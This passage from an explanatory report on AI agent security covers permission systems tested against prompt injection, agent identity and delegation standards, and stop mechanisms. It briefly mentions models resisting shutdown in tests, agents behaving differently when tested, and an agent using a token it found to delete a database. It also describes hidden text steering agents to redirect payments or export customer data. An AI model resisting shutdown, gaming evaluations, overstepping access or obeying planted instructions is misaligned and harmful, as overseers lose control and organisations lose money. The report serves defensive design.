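| AGENTCAP, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AGENTCAP, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| AGENTCAP, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Progent achieved this even though the researchers had set it to automatically approve every change that widened access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened access, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

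These are large improvements for a small drop in completed tasks, and they support those who want finer permissions. But Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's rules by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. They fixed the rules before testing and did not tailor them to particular attacks, which is fair practice. However, a manufacturer whose agent meets new situations every week has no such list of tasks to read, which was the original difficulty. Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once and did not test against attackers who study the defence and adapt to it. Even with no attack, AGENTCAP reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by two to seven percentage points.

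Some privilege controls can reduce task completion much more than others. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports that its own system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while task completion fell by up to 34% with a competing system, IsolateGPT.

Results for the same system vary too. When Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the protected agent completed 68% of tasks with no attack under way, about 13 points fewer than the unprotected agent. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss when a newer model, Sonnet-5, wrote Progent's rules. The two tests also used different models for the agent, so the choice of rule-writing model may not explain the whole gap. A buyer should still ask which model a vendor used before trusting its figures.

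### Access that stays open without an attack

A count of successful attacks covers only the calls an agent actually tried. If the model ignores a hostile instruction, the test records a successful defense, even if the permission system would have allowed the call.

Sharma and colleagues measured this unused access. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The hostile text instructs the agent to redirect a different standing order, for a music subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so permitting tools by name cannot allow the first change and block the second.

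The researchers generated 10,471 tests from the benchmark's 97 tasks. Each presents a permission system with one call at a certain point in a task and records whether it would allow it. They weighted the unneeded calls by harm, from 1 for reading something harmless to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered

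Suppose the only two unneeded calls are a balance check (weight 1) and a payment to a stranger (weight 27). A system that allows only the balance check scores 1/28, or about 4%, while one that allows only the payment scores 27/28, or about 96%.

They tested Progent and four other systems. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and keeps untrusted text out of planning. AC4A writes its rules once, at the start of a task. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would permit each call. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, also uses a model to judge each call. The table gives the results with Sonnet-5 making the decisions or writing the rules, followed by two lists the researchers used for comparison.

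| System | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Benchmark attacks left possible | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4% → 89.0% |
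| List of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
| Exact list written from the answers | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | Not measured |

Tighter access did not reliably mean fewer completed tasks. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of access open, yet the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher under Progent. A company that accepted AC4A's lower rate because it expected strict security to be inconvenient would have gained little or no extra security.

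The last row is the most relevant to the dispute. The researchers wrote that list from the benchmark's own solutions, specifying each call in detail, and it left almost nothing open while allowing 91% of the needed calls. Fine permissions work very well when the correct steps are already known. The real systems did not have those solutions, and even the best of them left about 40 times as much open. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct change to 1,200 but would also have allowed 12,000, zero or 0.01, while CaMeL blocked even the correct change.

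Some of that knowledge can be acquired during the task. When the researchers stopped Progent from updating its rules, its leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of needed calls it allowed hardly changed. This is good evidence that an organisation doesn't have to settle everything in advance.

The ranking is less certain. The first four systems in the table differ by less than the margin of error, and a system sometimes gave a different answer when the researchers repeated a question. For 73% of the tests, the researchers assigned the label "needed" or "unneeded" using their own rules, without confirmation from the benchmark. Auto mode's score covers only the calls its agent agreed to attempt. The standard attack failed even against the undefended agent, so the study could not show that a system with less leakage stops more real attacks.

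### Harm within the permitted limits

None of these systems can determine whether the manufacturer owes the money, so a false invoice that matches a real order still gets through. Permissions also don't cover what an agent writes. Hidden text could make the agent tell the finance director that a suspicious supplier is trustworthy, and the director might then approve the payment in person. Progent and AGENTCAP both leave out such attacks, which involve no forbidden call.

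Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. An agent that can read suppliers' bank details and send email can leak the details, although each permission is reasonable alone. AGENTCAP lets a company forbid such pairs, and a companion program checks the rules before launch. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found that the rules prohibited six and that none of the other 22 combined access to sensitive data with an outside channel.

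The same check found that the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. Every extra rule can introduce another mistake of this kind, and staff who are repeatedly refused by mistake may ask for broad access again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so. The experiments above measured some of this in simulations, but they did not follow a company's staff over months of ordinary work, when people would be most tempted to loosen the rules.

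Finer permissions are still worth having because they cap the loss whether a fraudster has misled the model or the model has made an error. For mistakes inside the cap, the manufacturer needs checks on the transaction itself. If the agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice, it could obtain a second valid token for the same £4,200. The payment system would catch this, however the agent reached its decision, if it marked each purchase order as paid.

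## Verified identity and delegated authority

If a manufacturer's payment system marks each purchase order as paid, it will refuse a duplicate payment, but the manufacturer can't tell which agent requested the duplicate unless each agent signs in under its own name. If an agent uses an employee's login, its actions look the same as the employee's in the records. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), an article by a security practitioner, describes an agent that uses an employee's token to access a customer database. Text on a web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list, and the monitoring system shows the employee running a legitimate export at 2 a.m.

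The employee may then have to prove that she was asleep. The same confusion helps a dishonest employee, who can pay a friend's company and blame the agent. A shared login destroys evidence strong enough to stop whoever was behind an action from denying it later. Such evidence is called non-repudiation, and NIST staff point out that finance and health care depend on it.

People share logins with agents because it is quick, and sometimes without noticing. A developer who runs an agent on her laptop under her own account gives it access to everything she can reach. An agent may also ask for a password halfway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more information. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information,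 but a user who types in a password anyway lets the agent impersonate her.

### Proving which agent is calling

The simplest alternative to a borrowed login is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. If each agent has its own key, a service can tell them apart, but engineers often leave static keys in configuration files and logs, where others can copy them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in such a place.

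A key pair lets an agent prove its identity without sending a secret. The agent signs messages with its private key, and other systems check the signatures with the matching public key. To sign in, the agent signs a new challenge each time, so someone who records the exchange can't reuse it later. A certificate is a signed statement from an authority that a public key belongs to a particular name. TechInformed reports that the six cyber agencies want developers to give every agent its own keys or certificates.

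The agent still has to get its first key from somewhere, and pasting a private key into a configuration file brings back the problem of stored secrets. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids this by giving a workload (a running piece of software) an identity based on where and how it is running. An administrator first registers a rule, for example that a program started from an approved software package on the accounts servers gets the name "invoice-agent". When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a helper program on the same machine. The helper uses the operating system to check which program made the request and, if it matches the rule, supplies a certificate that expires within hours and renews automatically.

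SPIFFE can show that the manufacturer's software is running on the manufacturer's server. It does not check the model's input, so an agent that has just read a fraudster's hidden instructions gets the same certificate as before.

The agent can use that certificate in mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS). TLS protects ordinary web traffic, and normally only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS both sides do, so the payment system can verify that the invoice agent is calling, and the agent can verify that it has reached the real payment system. The six agencies recommend mutual TLS for calls between agents and from agents to services. However, it covers only a single connection, so if the agent goes through a gateway, the payment system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. With or without a gateway, the certificate does not name the person whose authority the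 agent is using.

An OAuth 2.0 token is often a signed document with fields, called claims, for who issued it, whom it concerns, which system should accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The system that receives the token can check the signature without contacting the issuer. But most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to one key pair. When the agent requests a token, the server writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into it. The agent then attaches a short signed note to every request, giving the address it is calling, the time and a number it has not used before. The payment system checks that the signature matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the note without the agent's private key. NIST says this mitigates "many token theft scenarios".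 It doesn't help if the thief has also taken the private key or has tricked the agent into making the request.

NIST treats protecting tokens as a problem for all software. NIST (2026) announced on 15 September that its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse are final, so companies can follow them without waiting for the agency to finish its work on agents.

A registry lists the agents that a company has approved, along with their keys and roles, and the company's systems refuse any agent or key not on the list. This blocks, for example, a test agent that someone set up and forgot. The registry works only if it matches what is running, and staff cannot update it by hand fast enough to keep up with sub-agents that exist for 20 seconds. Booth and colleagues are considering System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard that companies use to create and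 remove staff accounts across many systems, as a way to do the same for agents.

Sub-agents also raise the question of what to register. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion about the identifiers that OAuth uses for client programs. It took place at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan thinks people in the field have not always distinguished precisely between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. If the manufacturer runs three copies of the invoice agent and one misreads a supplier's name, an identifier for the software alone won't show which copy made the mistake or which stored notes it had. The vendor, however, mainly needs to know which version was running.

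### From employee to agent to sub-agent

Suppose the finance director delegates supplier payments to the invoice agent, which has a sub-agent submit them. A single token issued under the OAuth token exchange standard (RFC 8693, January 2020) can record all three.

The director signs in, and the company's token server issues a token that names her. The invoice agent sends this token to the server together with proof of its own identity. If company policy lets this agent act for her, the server returns a new token that names them both. (At 2 a.m. her login will have expired, so the server must have a standing approval from her on file.) The sub-agent then repeats the exchange, using the invoice agent's token and its own proof of identity. The final token looks like this, in simplified form:

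```
{
  "iss": "company-token-server",
  "sub": "finance-director",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "pay-order-1187",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-subagent-7",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-2" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) names the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" names the agent making the request now, and the inner "act" names the agent that gave it the work. The issuer is listed under "iss", and "aud" (audience) names the only system that should accept the token.

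If the invoice agent had passed on the director's original token, everything under "act" would be missing. Letting the sub-agent sign in only as itself is also a mistake, because its token would then not identify the director.

| What the payment system can tell | Director's token passed on | Sub-agent's own token only | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority is in use | The director's | Unknown | The director's |
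| Which program sent the request | Unknown | The sub-agent | The sub-agent |
| Which agent gave it the work | Unknown | Unknown | The invoice agent |
| What access applies | Whatever the director's token allows | Whatever the sub-agent always has | One order |

The exchanged token is clearly the best of these, but a product that supports token exchange won't necessarily identify the agent. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the server issues a token naming only the person, so a company has to check that its server fills in the "act" field.

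RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its decision on the person and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents in the chain as information only. A payment system that follows the standard would therefore accept a request started by a compromised agent if the last agent was in good standing. Darinor calls this "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". The chain also depends on every agent exchanging its token. DPoP helps because a sub-agent that tries to reuse the invoice agent's token can't sign for it.

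Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues against forbidding agents to delegate at all, which a company might do to avoid the complexity. He comes from the tradition of capability security, in which a program proves its right to do something by holding an unforgeable permission for that particular thing. Engineers in that tradition have long observed that people who can't delegate properly share passwords instead, which is how many agents came to borrow logins.

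### Identity across company boundaries

All of this is easiest when one company runs the token server, the agents and the payment system. But the vendor may host the invoice agent, while another firm supplies the accounting software and a bank makes the payment. Several IETF groups are working on ways to pass identity and authority between companies.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how one application can obtain an access token for another when both trust the same identity provider, the service that handles a company's single sign-on. The employee signs in to the agent's application as usual. That application asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the accounting software, then exchanges the statement for an access token. The manufacturer's administrators can see and control the connection in one place,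 without relying on each employee to judge a consent screen. The grant doesn't help with a supplier whose systems trust a different identity provider.

Transaction Tokens are meant for requests that pass through many services. If a request to pay £4,200 entered a company's network, a token service would issue a short-lived, signed token recording who asked, through which software, and for what. Each service would pass the same token along, so a compromised service couldn't change the amount or the person's name without invalidating the signature.

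The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group works on how software in one system proves its identity to software in another. One of its projects is the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth.

| Work | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
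| Identity assertion grant | Access between applications that share a company login | Draft of the IETF's OAuth working group; revision 04, of 21 May 2026, expired on 22 November unless replaced |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying the details of a request through many services | In development as of August 2026 |
| WIMSE | Identity for software across different systems | Emerging standard as of August 2026 |
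| AIMS | Identity management for AI agents | Draft in the WIMSE group |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Authorisation for agents | Proposal; now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An extension of OAuth for agents | Proposal |

IETF drafts expire after about six months, and groups still working on one post a new revision, so an expiry date does not by itself mean that work has stopped. But a manufacturer that wrote any of these drafts into a contract today would commit its vendor to a text that may change. It could safely ask for SPIFFE, token exchange and DPoP, which engineers can already implement.

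Even with a finished standard, each company would still have to rely on the other's security practices. A reader commenting on NIST's August post argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the company that runs it, including its staff, servers and handling of keys. If a supplier's agent presents a valid certificate, the manufacturer can tell that the supplier's system issued it, but not whether a former employee of the supplier still has the key.

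### Agents that customers bring

Unlike the manufacturer, which can choose which agents enter its systems, an online shop has no control over which agents its customers use. If a customer gives a shopping agent her password, the shop sees an ordinary login. NIST says businesses in this position have "little to no control over the agentic identity" and may struggle to tell an agent from a person. A shop can't use a registry to block unknown agents if it can't tell that they are agents.

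In NIST's project, Booth and colleagues will first concentrate on agents inside organisations, where there is more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That makes sense for a laboratory demonstration, but it leaves banks and shops without help on how they will know when they are dealing with an agent, a question the FCA already expects financial firms to answer.

The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a key pair on the user's device and are much harder to give away. It is exploring how to issue agents their own authenticators, each bound to a user's identity. In principle, the customer could approve her agent once with a fingerprint, and the shop would then see both the agent and the customer it was acting for. NIST said in August that this work was in its early phases.

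Other organisations building ways to verify agents and obtain a person's approval include the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, and the face-verification firm iProov (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue*). A shop could use a company code to identify the business behind an agent, but not to confirm that the customer wanted the purchase.

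Card networks have an advantage because they already connect shops, banks and cardholders. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token for a registered agent to use. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, addresses authority more directly. The customer signs a "mandate", such as permission to buy running shoes for up to £100, and the shop and the card issuer can compare the purchase with it.

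These schemes help a shop recognise agents that identify themselves, but they do little about an agent that logs in with the customer's password and uses her saved card. NIST concludes that for consumers the secure method must also be the easy one, or they will keep sharing credentials.

Some shops may also use identification to keep agents out. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing advertisements threatens some business models. Its developer may therefore prefer that it pass for a person.

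Customers also have privacy reasons for caution. Flanagan notes that a customer's instructions to her agent can reveal more than a list of the airline websites she visited. She might ask for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs to know about the medical condition and perhaps nothing else. If the agent uses the same key everywhere, separate businesses could combine what they know about her.

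There are ways to limit this. OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth, can already give each website a different identifier for the same person, and agent identities could work the same way. Flanagan also points out that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. For example, a shoe shop needs proof that somebody will pay, and a valid payment mandate could provide that without the customer's name. If there were a dispute, an investigator could still trace the customer through the card issuer.

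### Whether existing standards are enough

According to the conference talk listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), NIST's 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE has released a summary of them, and some respondents have published their own submissions. Those submissions show what respondents disagree about, but not how many are on each side.

In their August post, which draws on the comments, NIST staff argue that established identity standards are the foundation for agents, because the failures they see are old ones: shared credentials, static keys and excessive access. They expect the standards to evolve. In October they continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

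In *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Khoury and Cerda strongly support applying existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, described agentic AI as an evolution of AI in its response to a separate NIST request about agent security.

Others think agents are a new class of actor. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that existing systems assume users are either people or service accounts (the logins that ordinary software uses), and that agents need a third category with its own authorisation model. This argument has some merit. A service account that runs a nightly backup needs the same access every night. An employee usually has more access than any one task requires, but also has judgement and can be fired for abusing that access. An agent has no fixed routine and cannot be fired, so rules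 written for people or service accounts may suit it badly.

SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, also sees agents as a new class, and wants identity and capabilities issued together to the environment in which an agent runs. Under its proposal, an agent that needs more access sends a request to a person or an authorised agent, written so that the approver can understand it without knowing the rest of the task. That is a sensible rule for the invoice agent's extra £200, and the manufacturer could adopt it with the standards it already has. Accepting that agents are different does not by itself mean that they need a different protocol. An OAuth token can already mark the invoice agent as an actor distinct from the director, and a policy decision point can apply stricter rules to every request with that mark.

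Commercial interest may also influence these positions. In its response, Aegis Labs condenses specifications it wrote itself, and Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, writes for a firm that builds "agent trust infrastructure". Companies that already sell products based on OAuth have the opposite interest.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, offers an explanation that fits both camps' evidence. In its answer to NIST's separate request, a group of its members wrote that agents need detailed results from identity systems that are still maturing in use. For example, OAuth can describe a payment of £4,200 to one supplier, but this doesn't help if the manufacturer's ten-year-old payment system reads only the label "make payments". On this account, a company may blame the standard for a failure caused by not installing it properly.

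### Identity and the right to act

A different objection is that knowing who an agent is doesn't establish that it should carry out a given act. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes this point about the identity layer now being built for agents on the web, which will let a website identify an agent but not determine whether to grant it access. David Forbes, who published a response to NIST's August post, wants systems to check for recognised authority before each consequential action and refuse if they can't establish it.

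The objection is correct, as the invoice fraud shows. Suppose hidden text persuades the invoice agent to pay a false invoice that matches a real order. The certificate is genuine, the token names the right director and both agents, and the DPoP signature is valid. Every identity check succeeds, but the money still goes to a criminal. The manufacturer does gain a reliable record of which agent paid and on whose behalf.

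The objection is weaker as a criticism of NIST, because OAuth covers authorisation as well as identity, and the NIST post itself recommends finer permissions alongside better credentials. Another reader of the post raised a version that is harder to answer, pointing out that an agent can switch tools, delegate and find a new route to its goal, with each step validly authorised, until nobody can tell whether it is still doing what the person asked. A record of who delegated to whom doesn't include the original purpose. Transaction Tokens and signed mandates are meant to record it, but somebody still has to judge whether an instruction such as "buy what we need for the trade fair" covers a £900 coffee machine.

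The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes that, in addition to a verified identity, an agent should need a certificate of safe behaviour, linked to insurance, before it can act in sensitive settings. An insurer might well test agents carefully because it would have money at stake. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may behave differently when tested. An agent may also change as it stores new notes, so a certificate could be a poor guide to its behaviour a few months later.

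### A test that could settle it

An experiment could show whether existing standards are adequate for agents, though not whether agents are "really" a new class of actor. NIST is well placed to run one, since its proposed project would build working examples with commercial products. SpruceID has asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credential-based capabilities. An agent using OAuth delegation returns to a token server each time it hands over work, whereas one using credential-based capabilities holds a signed permission that it can narrow and pass on by itself.

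A useful comparison would run the chain from director to sub-agent both ways, first inside one company and then across three. Researchers would count how often the payment system could correctly identify the person and the running copy of each agent, and how often a sub-agent got more access than its parent. They would also need to plant hostile instructions and test what happens when the token server is offline.

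If OAuth with token exchange correctly identified everyone in the delegation chain across all three companies, the case for a new protocol would be weak, and the remaining work would be deploying OAuth. If it identified everyone correctly within one company but lost the chain at the first company boundary, drafts such as WIMSE and Transaction Tokens would deserve priority. If agents under both systems still made many payments that the director had not intended, even with every name in the token correct, that would support the view that verifying identity is the wrong way to control agents.

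The test should also last long enough for some users to lose patience. Any of these systems can work for an afternoon in a laboratory, but the shared login came about because people needed an agent running quickly. Researchers would learn more by following a few hundred employees for several months and counting how many went back to giving the agent their password.

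## Stopping an agent in time

When each agent has its own identity, a company can revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. But revoking access may not stop the agent. People use "kill switch" to mean at least five mechanisms: requiring human approval before an action, interrupting a task, revoking credentials, shutting down the process, and reversing the effects. A company with only one of these may discover during an incident that it needed another.

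### What each mechanism stops

Requiring human approval lets a person stop an agent's action before it happens. The software that runs the agent's tools holds a request, such as a payment to a new supplier, until a clerk has reviewed it. The payment system should tie the approval to the exact amount and bank account so that the agent can't change them afterwards. Approval can't stop an action that nobody thought to list as needing it, and it depends on the clerk noticing what is wrong.

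An agent runs in a loop, so the surrounding software can check for a stop signal before each step and halt the agent if there is one. This is more reliable than typing "stop" into a chat window, which works only if the model follows the instruction. In some tests AI models have resisted shutdown, so a stop mechanism shouldn't depend on the model obeying it. Halting the agent doesn't cancel a step already under way. If the agent has just submitted a batch of 500 payments, the bank will still process them.

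With revocation, the company disables the agent's account so that the agent gets no new tokens and, ideally, other systems reject the old ones. The program keeps running, so it can still change files on its own computer or use a credential it has found elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did.

Shutdown ends the program, whatever the model outputs. But many servers automatically restart a program that stops, because engineers usually want it to recover from crashes. Shutdown can also erase the agent's working memory, which may be the easiest place to find out which payments were half-finished. And a token stays valid after the program ends, so someone who stole a copy may still be able to use it.

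Reversal means undoing what the agent has already done. Staff might restore a database from a backup, cancel a payment before the bank sends it, or ask a supplier for a refund. Restoring a database also erases legitimate changes made since the backup, and staff cannot take back an email that a supplier has read. Reversal is easiest when the system delays the effect of an action, as Railway now does with deletions.

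Suppose the invoice agent starts paying suppliers twice. By the time a clerk notices, it has made 40 wrong payments, 10 more are in the bank's queue, and a sub-agent is preparing another 20. The table shows what happens if the clerk uses only one mechanism.

| Mechanism | 40 payments made | 10 payments in the bank's queue | 20 payments the sub-agent is preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring approval from now on | No effect | No effect | Wait for a person, if the rule covers the sub-agent |
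| Interrupting the main agent | No effect | No effect | Continue, unless the signal also reaches the sub-agent |
| Revoking the main agent's credentials | No effect | Usually no effect | Continue, if the sub-agent has its own valid token |
| Shutting down the main agent | No effect | No effect | Continue, if the sub-agent runs as a separate program |
| Reversal | Refunds, if the suppliers agree | Cancelled, if the bank allows it | Nothing to reverse yet |

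### The arithmetic of delay

Revocation often takes effect late. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they go on accepting a token after the company has disabled the agent's account. The number of calls the agent can still make is:

further calls = calls per second × seconds left on the token

If a company disables an agent's account just after the agent receives a 15-minute token, an agent that makes 5 calls a second can make up to 5 × 900 = 4,500 more calls. With a 60-second token, the maximum is 5 × 60 = 300. If the company disables the account at a random moment in the token's life, the agent makes half the maximum number of calls on average.

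The company can reduce the number further by having the payment system check every request with a policy decision point, so that only calls already in progress get through. Some systems save time by reusing a decision for a few seconds, so a stop takes slightly longer to take effect.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Further calls at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 900 seconds | 4,500 |
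| 60-second token | 60 seconds | 300 |
| Check on every request, with answers reused for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 25 |
| Fresh check on every request | Almost none | Those already in progress |

Shorter delays make the company more dependent on its central servers. If 1,000 agents each renew a token every 15 minutes, the token server handles about one renewal a second. With 60-second tokens it handles about 17, and if it breaks down, every agent loses access within a minute. A company that checks every request also has to decide what happens when the decision point doesn't respond. Refusing the request is safer for payments, because otherwise an attacker could defeat revocation by knocking the decision point offline.

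Every system the agent uses has to make the check. If the payment system checks each request but the supplier database accepts any unexpired token, the agent can keep changing suppliers' bank details for up to 15 minutes.

The token's lifetime is also only part of the delay. Suppose the clerk takes 10 minutes to notice the duplicate payments and another 2 minutes to reach someone who can disable the account. The agent makes 3,600 calls in that time. With a 15-minute token, the total could reach 8,100. A 60-second token lowers that maximum to 3,900, but 3,600 of those calls happen before anyone disables the account. Revoking access even faster would prevent few calls, so the company would do better to shorten the 12 minutes or set a limit that works without a person. The payment system could, for example, refuse more than 20 payments an hour from this agent unless a clerk raises the limit.

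### Sub-agents and half-finished payments

If the company disables only the main agent, three sub-agents with their own 15-minute tokens, each working at the same speed, could make another 13,500 calls between them. If the sub-agents can also renew their tokens, expiry won't limit the number of calls. Staff should block new tokens for the whole group before cancelling the existing ones, because otherwise the main agent may create a new sub-agent while they are working through the list.

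AGENTCAP's linked tokens make this simple, but it is harder when a sub-agent has logged in to another company's service and obtained a separate credential there. Stephen T, in *Response to Consultation*, therefore wants revocation to cover an agent's active sessions and tool access as well as its credentials and those of its sub-agents. Some services check a token only when the connection opens, so a session can stay open after the token is revoked.

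A half-finished transaction needs different treatment. Suppose an agent settles an invoice by sending the payment and then marking the purchase order as paid. If someone stops it between the two steps, the money has gone but the order still looks unpaid, so the agent may pay again when it restarts.

If both records are in one database, engineers can make the two changes a single transaction, so either both happen or neither does. They can't do this when a bank sends the money, but the agent's software can record a unique reference before it requests the payment, and the bank can refuse a second request with the same reference. After a stop, staff compare the references with the bank's records to see which payments went through. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop to bring the system to a safe state, which for this agent probably means finishing the current payment and starting no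 more. A batch of 500 payments would need stopping points within the batch.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital failed to stop its automated trading software in time. The software contained no AI, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually full account of why nobody halted it sooner.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the old function kept sending child orders after it had filled the customer's order.

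While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These resulted in about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and, in the other 74, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

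Knight had people monitoring, but they had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had breached Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight settled for a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss was a much stronger reason to install a working stop than the risk of a fine.

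Knight Capital reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met regulatory requirements. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One of Knight's trading groups had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but the firm had not applied this technology to the router.

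Few AI agents will act 1,500 times a second, so people will have more time to stop them. But staff could take longer to notice a problem, because an agent may make a different mistake each time, whereas the router repeated the same one.

### Whether people read what they approve

Approval is the only one of the five mechanisms that can prevent an irreversible action, which is a good reason for regulators to require it. A person may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a supplier closed last week. The FSB's June draft describes a large bank whose agent watches for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, which the bank's fraud analysts review before they take effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year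 earlier. The draft doesn't separate the effect of the analysts' review from everything else the bank did, but approval suits this setting because the analysts are experts and each decision is important enough to justify their time.

Having people approve every action, however, can require many reviewers. If an agent makes 5 calls a second and a careful review takes 10 seconds, the company needs 50 people reviewing without a break. This is the practical problem behind Breeden's doubts. Members of an AI group convened by the Bank of England had raised it earlier. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their view that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents.

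Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank and the FSB think retaining overall accountability is more important. This is compatible with the FSB's guidance, which asks for approval only when an action meets certain triggers. But accountability can't replace a stop mechanism. Although it gives a senior manager a reason to install one, it can't stop a payment that an agent is about to send.

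NIST staff warn of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click "allow" just to keep the work moving. This can happen even when a company has enough reviewers. They compare it to an attack on login systems, in which a thief who has someone's password sends approval prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Reflexive approval also makes the records unreliable as evidence, because they show that a person agreed to something they never considered. Stephen T, who has worked in fraud detection for two decades, adds that criminals could exploit consent fatigue by sending reviewers many harmless requests before the harmful one.

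The most direct measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

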